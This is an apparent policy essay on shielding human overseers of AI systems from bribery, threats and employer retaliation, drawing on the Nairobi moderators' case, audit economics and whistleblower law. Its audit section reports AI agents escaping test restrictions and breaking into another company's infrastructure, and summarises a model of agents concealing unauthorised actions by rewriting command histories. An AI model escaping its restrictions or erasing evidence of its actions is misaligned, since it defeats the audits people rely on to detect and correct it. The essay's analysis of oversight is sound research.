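*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) adapts methods for catching colluding people to AI agents. It sensibly recommends responding to a weak signal with closer scrutiny, to a stronger one with an audit, and with sanctions only when confidence is high. It also recommends random audits, so that agents can't learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

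A flag on an overseer may justify re-reviewing more of that person's decisions, ideally mixed in with other people's so that the reviewer doesn't know whom the program flagged. It doesn't justify suspension, a note in the personnel file or a warning to colleagues. A moderator who handles a language spoken in a war zone will have unusual figures for innocent reasons. And some of the eight compromised people may be victims of threats, so a public accusation could endanger them by alerting whoever is threatening them.

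Employers can misuse the method too. A program that flags doctors for rejecting the scanner's advice unusually often will pick out the doctor who is doing the job best. Someone outside management should therefore choose which patterns the program flags, and include suspiciously frequent agreement with the scanner. If the screening program is itself a high-risk AI system, as many tools that evaluate workers' behaviour are, Article 26 will require the employer to tell the affected workers and their representatives before using it.

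The closest recent evidence on AI screening comes from logs of AI agents. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their restrictions and broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts to analyse, many millions of words or word-parts long, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI models caught about 98% of one type of cheating by agents. It gives a figure of 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, which means 40% of flags were correct. That share could be much lower when AI screens the records of human overseers, because it depends on how common the misconduct is.

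### Audits when the evidence can be erased

The Hugging Face incident also prompted a theoretical analysis of when audits work. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) model an AI agent that chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action. If it chooses the unauthorised action, it also decides how much effort to put into hiding it, for example by rewriting a command history. The agent's provider audits it at random and sets the penalty.

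In the standard economic theory of crime, a large penalty can make up for rare inspections. Gans and Holden find that this works for every type of agent in their model under three conditions: the evidence survives attempts to conceal it, the agent can't find out beforehand whether an audit is coming, and the company can make the penalty as large as necessary. If the agent can erase the evidence for less than it gains from the violation, no penalty or audit rate will deter every type.

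Suppose a human overseer is offered a bribe of €10,000, the employer audits 10% of decisions, and the penalty for taking the bribe is €150,000. If the evidence survives, the expected penalty is €15,000, so the bribe isn't worth taking. But if the overseer can erase all the evidence at a cost of €2,000 in effort and favours, the bribe leaves a profit of €8,000, even if the employer audits every decision and doubles the penalty. If an append-only log raises the cost of erasing the evidence to €12,000, the overseer can expect to lose money whether or not they erase it.

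In their model, stronger auditing deters some agents, but those who still break the rules hide the evidence better, so the share of them who get caught can fall. Suppose an overseer faces a penalty of €20,000, and hiding the evidence costs €2,000 and makes an audit only a quarter as likely to succeed. At an audit rate of 10%, hiding would reduce the expected penalty by only €1,500, so the overseer doesn't bother, and the employer catches the overseer 10% of the time. At a rate of 20%, hiding reduces the expected penalty by €3,000, so the overseer hides the evidence and is caught only 5% of the time. An employer that doubles its audits and finds less corruption therefore can't assume that corruption has fallen.

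Secrecy about the draw matters most when audits are rare. Gans and Holden show that if the agent can pay to learn whether an audit is coming, the audit rate can't fall below a certain minimum, however large the penalty. They argue that in the July incident, the evidence of the main violation withstood the agents' attempts to alter it. They attribute the failures to the penalty and the timing. A disqualified agent could lose no more than its credit for the task, and OpenAI had fixed the grader in advance, which made it worth learning about.

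The paper models AI agents mathematically and doesn't test its results on human overseers, though Gans and Holden say the mechanisms also apply to people. The result about erasable evidence carries over best, because it depends only on whether a violation is worth the effort of hiding it, which a bribed clerk can judge as well as an AI agent can. An employer that can't protect the evidence has to reduce what a corrupt decision is worth, for example by splitting up the work.

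The case for rare audits applies poorly to human overseers. A company that trains an AI agent can write almost any penalty into the agent's objective, but a clerk can't lose more than they own, and few people would take a job in which one wrongful finding could ruin them. Employers of human overseers therefore have to audit more often than the model would require for an AI agent. The agent in the model also knows the exact odds of an audit, while people often misjudge them.

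The model fits threatened overseers least well. If an overseer's family is in danger, giving in protects the family, and no penalty an employer could decently impose would outweigh that. Protected evidence still helps the employer discover and reverse what the overseer did under threat, but it doesn't make the overseer any safer.

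## Protecting overseers from threats and acting on their reports

Content moderators in Nairobi who reviewed Ethiopian posts for Facebook say that the Oromo Liberation Army, a rebel group outlawed by Ethiopia, threatened them for taking down its videos. They worked for Sama, a Kenyan outsourcing company under contract to Facebook's owner, Meta. Their job was to judge posts, not to oversee AI systems, so their case is indirect evidence about threats to AI overseers. But a group that wants its videos left up has the same reason to threaten anyone who can overrule an automated moderation system.

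### What the moderators say happened

Reuters' *Exclusive-Meta contractor dismissed threats to moderators by Ethiopia rebels* (2024) describes affidavits (sworn written statements) filed in a lawsuit over the moderators' dismissal. One moderator stated that the Oromo Liberation Army (OLA) told moderators to stop removing its content or face "dire consequences", and that his supervisor dismissed his concerns. Another received a message listing his and his colleagues' names and addresses, and has since been afraid even to visit his family in Ethiopia.

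The moderators say that Sama accused them of creating a fake account and inventing the messages. Sama later agreed to investigate and sent one moderator, whom the rebels had publicly identified, to a safehouse.

Sama told Reuters it could not comment on the allegations, and neither Meta nor the OLA responded. The affidavits are therefore one side's account, and the court has not yet heard the witnesses.

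About 185 moderators sued Meta, Sama and a second contractor, Majorel, in 2023. They say they lost their jobs for trying to organise a union, and that Majorel then refused to hire them. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it, but the Court of Appeal rejected this in September 2024, according to Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*. The labour court later refused to wait for an appeal to the Supreme Court, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *Court allows Facebook moderators’ case against Meta to proceed*.

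In April 2026 the court ordered a Meta director and several witnesses for Sama to appear for cross-examination, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). It had not yet set a hearing date. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the dispute was still going on in November, when a human rights organisation called for compensation and investigations. The claims concern forced labour, trafficking, discrimination, dismissal and damage to mental health, so even a final judgment may not settle who sent the threats.

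If the affidavits are accurate, protection failed at several points:

- The rebels obtained the moderators' names and addresses. The press reports don't explain how.
- A supervisor could dismiss a report of a threat without anyone else looking at it.
- Sama treated the messages as fakes first and investigated later, so the moderators had no protection while they tried to convince their employer.
- Only one moderator is known to have gone to a safehouse, although a message had listed several people.
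- There is no report that anyone moved decisions about the OLA's posts to reviewers it couldn't reach, so the rebels still had a reason to threaten the same people.
- Relatives in Ethiopia remained within the rebels' reach.

Sama's suspicion was plausible, since anyone can set up an account and send a message from it. But an employer can protect people before it knows whether a threat is genuine. Suppose two weeks in a safe place cost $3,000, and nine out of ten reported threats are false. The employer would then spend $30,000 for each person in real danger, which is modest if the alternative might be someone's death.

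### Keeping names and addresses from outsiders

The employer can make overseers harder to find by leaving their names off decision letters and public web pages, restricting access to staff lists, and keeping home addresses in a separate system from the one that assigns work. These measures cost little and work before anyone makes a threat.

Secrecy is also fragile, because an overseer's family can't change a leaked home address as easily as a stolen password. The bribes at Coinbase and the staff list in the Rotterdam customs case suggest that outsiders will pay insiders for this kind of information. Secrecy is even harder to keep when few people can do the job. If a company has only six reviewers who read Afaan Oromo, someone who knows that a neighbour speaks it and works there can probably guess the neighbour's job. A doctor who talks to patients can't be anonymous at all.

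Going to court or to the press can also reveal people's identities. Some news reports of the OLA threats printed the full names of the moderators who described them, while Claims Journal left the names out. In a separate suit by 30 former moderators, one claimant appears under a code name (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). A threatened overseer's lawyer should ask for a code name before filing anything.

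Anonymity also has a drawback for the public. A user who doesn't know who removed a post can't point out that the reviewer has a grudge. Someone inside the organisation therefore has to know the names and check for conflicts of interest. Anonymity also can't protect overseers from their own employer.

### Moving the decision out of reach

When an outsider threatens an overseer, the employer can give the decision to someone in another city or country. The outsider can then no longer get what it wants by threatening the original overseer, provided it knows about the change. A company could announce in advance that a team abroad decides all disputes about armed groups' posts, without naming anyone on the team.

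When a threatened overseer's work moves to new reviewers, they may lack the language or local knowledge, and decisions may take longer. The person making the threats may also find the new reviewers, or may use threats to get rid of strict overseers. If a clinic takes every threatened doctor off the AI scanner, a vendor who dislikes one doctor's overrides can have that doctor removed by frightening them. The replacement has to be at least as strict, and someone should compare the two people's decisions afterwards.

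Moving the decision also doesn't protect people from revenge for past decisions. Someone who removed a hundred of the OLA's videos last year may be in danger even after changing jobs, and may have to relocate. Whether foreign staff can do so depends on immigration law. Many of the Nairobi moderators came from other African countries, and one told Hendrix (2023), in *Checking on the Progress of Content Moderators in Africa*, that most of those in the lawsuit had expired immigration papers and that many probably couldn't afford a flight home. Ethiopia could also be the most dangerous place for an Ethiopian moderator to go. An employer that recruits abroad should agree in advance to pay for a move to a third country and to help with the visa.

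### Duress signals

An overseer could send a duress signal, or hidden alarm, by entering a second password that opens the software as usual but alerts a security team, or by saying a harmless-sounding phrase in a phone call. The signal matters most when the outsider making the threat is in the room or watching the screen, because someone who receives a threatening letter can usually phone for help later.

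Deciding how the software should respond to the signal is the hard part. If the overseer enters the signal while restoring a post and the post stays down, the outsider will suspect an alarm. When a decision is reversible, it may be safer to let it take effect and undo it once the overseer is safe. Releasing a dangerous AI model might be impossible to undo, because outsiders could copy it within minutes. The company could delay every release by 24 hours, so that a release under duress would look like any other while the security team stopped it.

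There will be false alarms. If 200 overseers log in on 220 days a year and type the wrong password by accident once in 10,000 log-ins, the security team will get about four false alarms a year, and real ones may be rarer. That rate is tolerable if the first response is a discreet check on the person, but not if it is sending a police car to their house.

Overseers need to practise the duress signal because they may forget it under stress. The signal must not go to the overseer's manager, who may be the source of the pressure. No study described here measures how well duress signals work for AI overseers, so the case for them rests on their low cost and common sense.

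### Legal defence and protection for families

A company under review can threaten an evaluator with a lawsuit that would cost more to defend than the evaluator earns in a year. The employer should promise in writing to pay the legal costs and any damages if an evaluator is sued over an honest decision. The promise should still apply after the evaluator leaves, because a lawsuit can come years later.

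The evaluator should choose the lawyer, since the employer may prefer to settle by withdrawing the report. The promise also depends on the employer's ability to pay. A small nonprofit facing one of the largest AI companies might need insurance or a shared defence fund, though an insurer may want the right to settle.

Threats against relatives are harder to counter. An employer can pay for a hotel, better locks or a temporary move, and can ask the police to warn a school. It can't do much for an overseer's parents if they live in a region where an armed group operates, and the police are no help when the threat comes from the state they serve. Families may also refuse to move because a spouse has a job and children have friends. For the decisions most likely to attract threats, it may be better to choose overseers whose close relatives live beyond the outsider's reach, although this would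 exclude many of the people who know the region best and could amount to unlawful discrimination. The employer should at least tell applicants about the risk before they accept the job.

### Barring dismissal for doing the job

When the threat comes from the employer, a useful model is the data protection officer, who checks an organisation's compliance with EU privacy law. Under Article 38(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organisation may not tell the officer how to carry out their tasks, or dismiss or penalise them for doing so. The officer also reports directly to the highest level of management. The EU's AI Act has no equivalent for human overseers.

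An employer could adopt the rule by putting it in the overseers' contracts. The clinic's business director could not then lawfully dismiss the doctor for rejecting the scanner's advice. The ban on instructions would need changing, because a company has to tell its moderators which rules to apply. The ban could instead cover only instructions about individual cases, except those given through a formal appeal that leaves a record.

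An employer that is barred from dismissing overseers for doing their job can nearly always find another reason. In *Leistritz*, a 2022 case before the EU's Court of Justice, the employer said it had dismissed its data protection officer because it was outsourcing the work. The court held that national law may protect such officers more strongly than the GDPR does. Germany allows their dismissal only for a serious cause, and a reorganisation usually isn't one. But stronger protection makes it harder to remove an overseer who is careless or corrupt. A reasonable compromise is to let the employer dismiss an overseer only after someone outside the chain of command has reviewed the overseer's decisions.

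The ban should also cover refusing to renew a temporary contract, or the employer can wait for the contract to expire. It should bind clients as well as employers. In early 2023, Meta closed the Nairobi hub that Sama ran for it, although Meta was not the moderators' formal employer. If the ban applied only to Sama, a client could still end the contract of an entire team that had made unwelcome decisions. The client could promise not to end a contract because of individual decisions, although that would be difficult to enforce.

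### Why threatened people stay silent

Most of these protections start with a report, and making a report can be dangerous. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel analyse this problem as a game between three people. The first may be misbehaving, the second can see it, and the third can intervene but depends on the second's reports. The first can threaten to retaliate if the third intervenes.

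If the third party acts only after a true report, any action reveals to the person making threats that somebody reported, even if that person never sees the report. As in the "plata o plomo" model, nobody has to carry out a threat that succeeds. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that someone who responds too closely to reports will stop receiving them. The solution is to sometimes intervene without a report.

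Suppose a gang threatens a moderator and thinks there is a 20% chance that the moderator will tell the employer. The employer always moves moderators who report threats to other cases, and the gang can see the move. The table shows what the gang can infer if the employer also moves moderators who have reported nothing.

| Chance of being moved without a report | Chance that a moved moderator reported |
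|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 50% | 33% |

A few random moves hardly protect anyone, because the gang already knows whom it threatened. If 50% of moderators were moved at random, the gang would usually be wrong to blame a moderator for being moved. Punishing every moderator who was moved would mean punishing half of those who obeyed, so obeying would offer much less safety. The gang would also have to spend money and take risks to punish people who had done what it asked.

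Moving half the moderators at random takes little extra work if the software already assigns cases at random, as it should to make bribery harder. An observer can then infer almost nothing from a moderator's absence from a case. A move to a safehouse is harder to keep secret, because an employer can't send half its staff to one.

The theory allows for ignoring some reports as well as intervening without one. But an overseer who reports a threat may be in danger, so an employer shouldn't ignore the report. All of the noise therefore has to come from intervening without a report.

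Heavier punishment for the person making threats doesn't necessarily encourage reports either. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models offenders who can commit several offences and witnesses who fear retaliation. In this model, if a court adds up the accusations to decide whether the defendant committed at least one unspecified offence, and punishes conviction severely, the witnesses' reports can become almost worthless as evidence. An employer that plans to dismiss a manager once enough overseers have complained should therefore look into each complaint separately.

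### The survey of garment workers in Bangladesh

One experiment tested whether this kind of noise makes people more willing to report. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues worked with a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh whose managers wanted to know how common harassment was. The researchers surveyed 2,245 workers by phone about threats, physical harassment and sexual harassment by their direct supervisors. According to J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*, they randomly assigned the workers to nine groups that received different combinations of techniques for encouraging honest answers.

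The main technique was "hard garbling". The survey automatically records a fixed share of "no" answers as "yes" and never changes a "yes". A worker whose record contains a complaint can therefore say that the computer put it there, and a supervisor who sees the record can't tell whether that is true.

Suppose 1,000 workers take part, 60 answer "yes", and the survey changes a fifth of the other 940 answers. The records then show 60 + 188 = 248 complaints, of which only 24% are real. The company can still recover the true rate, because it knows the size of the noise:

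(24.8% − 20%) / (100% − 20%) = 6%.

In Bangladesh, reporting rose sharply compared with direct questions. The last column applies the published increases to the original rates.

| Behaviour by the supervisor | Reported when asked directly | Increase with hard garbling | Resulting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 290% | about 5.9% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 271% | about 6.7% |
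| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 45% | about 14.4% |

By these figures, direct questions missed about three-quarters of the physical and sexual harassment that workers would report with the extra protection. They missed only about a third of the threatening behaviour, perhaps because workers found it less risky or less shameful to mention.

Boudreau and colleagues found that the other techniques did not increase reports, whether interviewers first spent time building rapport or the survey left out which team a worker belonged to. The second result is convenient because an employer needs to know the team to find out where the problem is. An earlier version of the paper adds that harassment was not confined to a minority of managers and that victims were often isolated in their teams, so an employer that waits for a second complaint before acting may wait a long time.

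The experiment had no independent record of what the supervisors had done, so some of the extra reports could be false. It also studied harassment by a boss, and someone whose family has been threatened by a gang may not trust a statistical trick, particularly if they don't understand it. Still, it was a randomised experiment that found large effects among people who had reason to fear retaliation, which is better evidence than most safeguards in this area have.

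An employer of AI overseers could ask them every few months whether anyone has put pressure on them over a decision. An outside organisation should run the survey and randomly change some answers before anyone at the employer sees them. The results would show roughly how common pressure is among several hundred overseers, but almost nothing about a group of twelve, because two or three false complaints would obscure a real one. The survey also can't identify who needs a safehouse, so the employer still needs a confidential way for individuals to ask for help.

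### What the law protects

EU law gives the broadest protection to people who report. The Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers people who learn of breaches of EU law through their work, and Article 87 of the AI Act has applied it to breaches of that Act since 2 August 2026. Employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. A person can also go straight to the authorities. If an employer dismisses or demotes someone who reported, the employer must prove it had other reasons.

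The Directive protects people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, as well as colleagues and relatives who could suffer at work because of the report. But it defines retaliation as occurring in a work-related context. That could include a client getting an overseer removed, but it would not include a rebel group threatening an overseer's parents. Three months is also a long time for an overseer to wait for an answer when facing an immediate threat at home.

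Another gap lasts until December 2027, when the duties on human oversight start to apply to most high-risk systems. The Directive covers breaches that have occurred or are very likely to occur. A doctor who reports today that their clinic punishes staff for overriding its AI system may not be reporting a breach of the AI Act, though the conduct might break medical or employment law.

The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a model's provider can use it to report suspected breaches and answer follow-up questions anonymously. For example, an evaluator at an outside firm could tell the Office that a developer had pressed for changes to a safety report. The tool keeps reports confidential, but any protection from retaliation comes from the EU Whistleblower Directive.

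California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced AI models from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The protection applies only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not cover contractors, such as evaluators at independent firms, even when they test the same model as a protected employee. It also does not cover hospital or benefits staff.

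At the federal level, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover independent contractors as well as current and former employees, and let them complain to the Department of Labor. The bill still appears to be pending. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Contractors | Threats from outside the employer |
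|---|---|---|---|
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Applies to the AI Act | Yes | Only through the person's work |
| AI Office's reporting tool | Open | Can use it | No protection of its own |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Apparently still pending | Yes, if passed | No |

None of these laws was written for overseers threatened by criminals. They have to rely on the police and on whatever their employer has promised. For outsourced staff, it may be unclear which company should help. In August 2026 Kenya's parliament approved changes to a business bill that would make outsourcing firms answer workers' claims even when another company benefits from the work. Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026) argue in *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* that this in effect frees clients such as Meta from legal responsibility. A client that wants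 its contractor's overseers to be safe should therefore accept reports from them directly and write the cost of protecting them into the contract.

### How to respond to a report

Suppose a clerk in the invented benefits office calls a confidential number to report that a man has shown them a photograph of their daughter outside her school and wants six flagged claims cleared. The clerk has already cleared two. The office should take five steps, in this order.

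The first step is to protect the clerk and the daughter. Whoever answers the call asks where they both are, whether the man knows their address, and how to reach the clerk safely. The person taking the call brings in the police if the clerk agrees or the danger is immediate. The clerk's manager may be involved and doesn't need to know yet. The person taking the call should not ask for proof or tell the clerk to confront the man or keep him talking.

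**2. Suspending authority on full pay.** The office takes away the clerk's power to clear flags, so the clerk can truthfully say they can no longer clear them. It should make the change look routine, for example by moving the clerk and several colleagues to other duties at the same time. The clerk keeps full pay, including any bonus. At a salary of €2,800 a month, three months' pay costs €8,400, compared with the €432,000 a year that a fraud ring could gain from a compliant clerk.

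Stopping the clerk's pay would punish the clerk for calling and discourage others from doing so. One of the Nairobi moderators told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had gone eight months without the salaries a court had ordered. Their case was about dismissal, but it shows how quickly people without pay become unable to afford a move or a lawyer. Someone might invent a threat to get paid leave, but the office can reduce this risk by offering other work where that is safe.

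**3. Preserving the records.** Someone other than the clerk copies the relevant logs, messages, call records and camera footage, and stops any automatic deletion. They give a cryptographic hash of the copies to an outside witness. The clerk's phone may hold the best evidence, but it may also be the man's only way of contacting the clerk, so an investigator should copy what is needed and return the phone.

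**4. Other people should retake the decisions.** The new reviewers should start with the two cleared claims, then redo the clerk's other decisions back to at least the date of the first contact. They shouldn't rely entirely on the clerk's memory of that date, because a frightened or embarrassed person may leave out the early approaches. If the clerk decides 30 claims a week and the contact began six weeks ago, the reviewers have 180 claims to decide again, which takes 45 hours at 15 minutes each.

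If the office stopped the two payments immediately, the fraud ring would know that the clerk had talked. The office can instead wait a few days and stop them as part of a larger check that includes unrelated claims, though waiting might cost it a few hundred euros. But if an evaluator approved a dangerous AI model under threat, the developer has to stop the release immediately. If at all possible, the evaluator's family should be somewhere safe before the announcement.

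**5. Find out whether it was a bribe, a threat or both.** An investigator who doesn't report to the clerk's manager should wait until now to ask whether the clerk took money. The first four steps are the same whatever the answer, so waiting does no harm. A clerk who had accepted €200 before the photograph appeared might have hung up if the first question on the phone had been "Did he pay you?"

The order of events matters more than the clerk's description of them. An investigator can compare the dates of the first payment, the first threatening message, the first changed decision and the report. A clerk who called before any audit began is more believable than one who mentioned a threat only after an auditor asked for the files, although real victims sometimes report late too. The office should promise in advance to count an early report strongly in the overseer's favour, even if the overseer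 took money first. It can't promise that prosecutors will do the same, because the legal defence of duress is narrow. The clerk therefore needs an independent lawyer before this interview.
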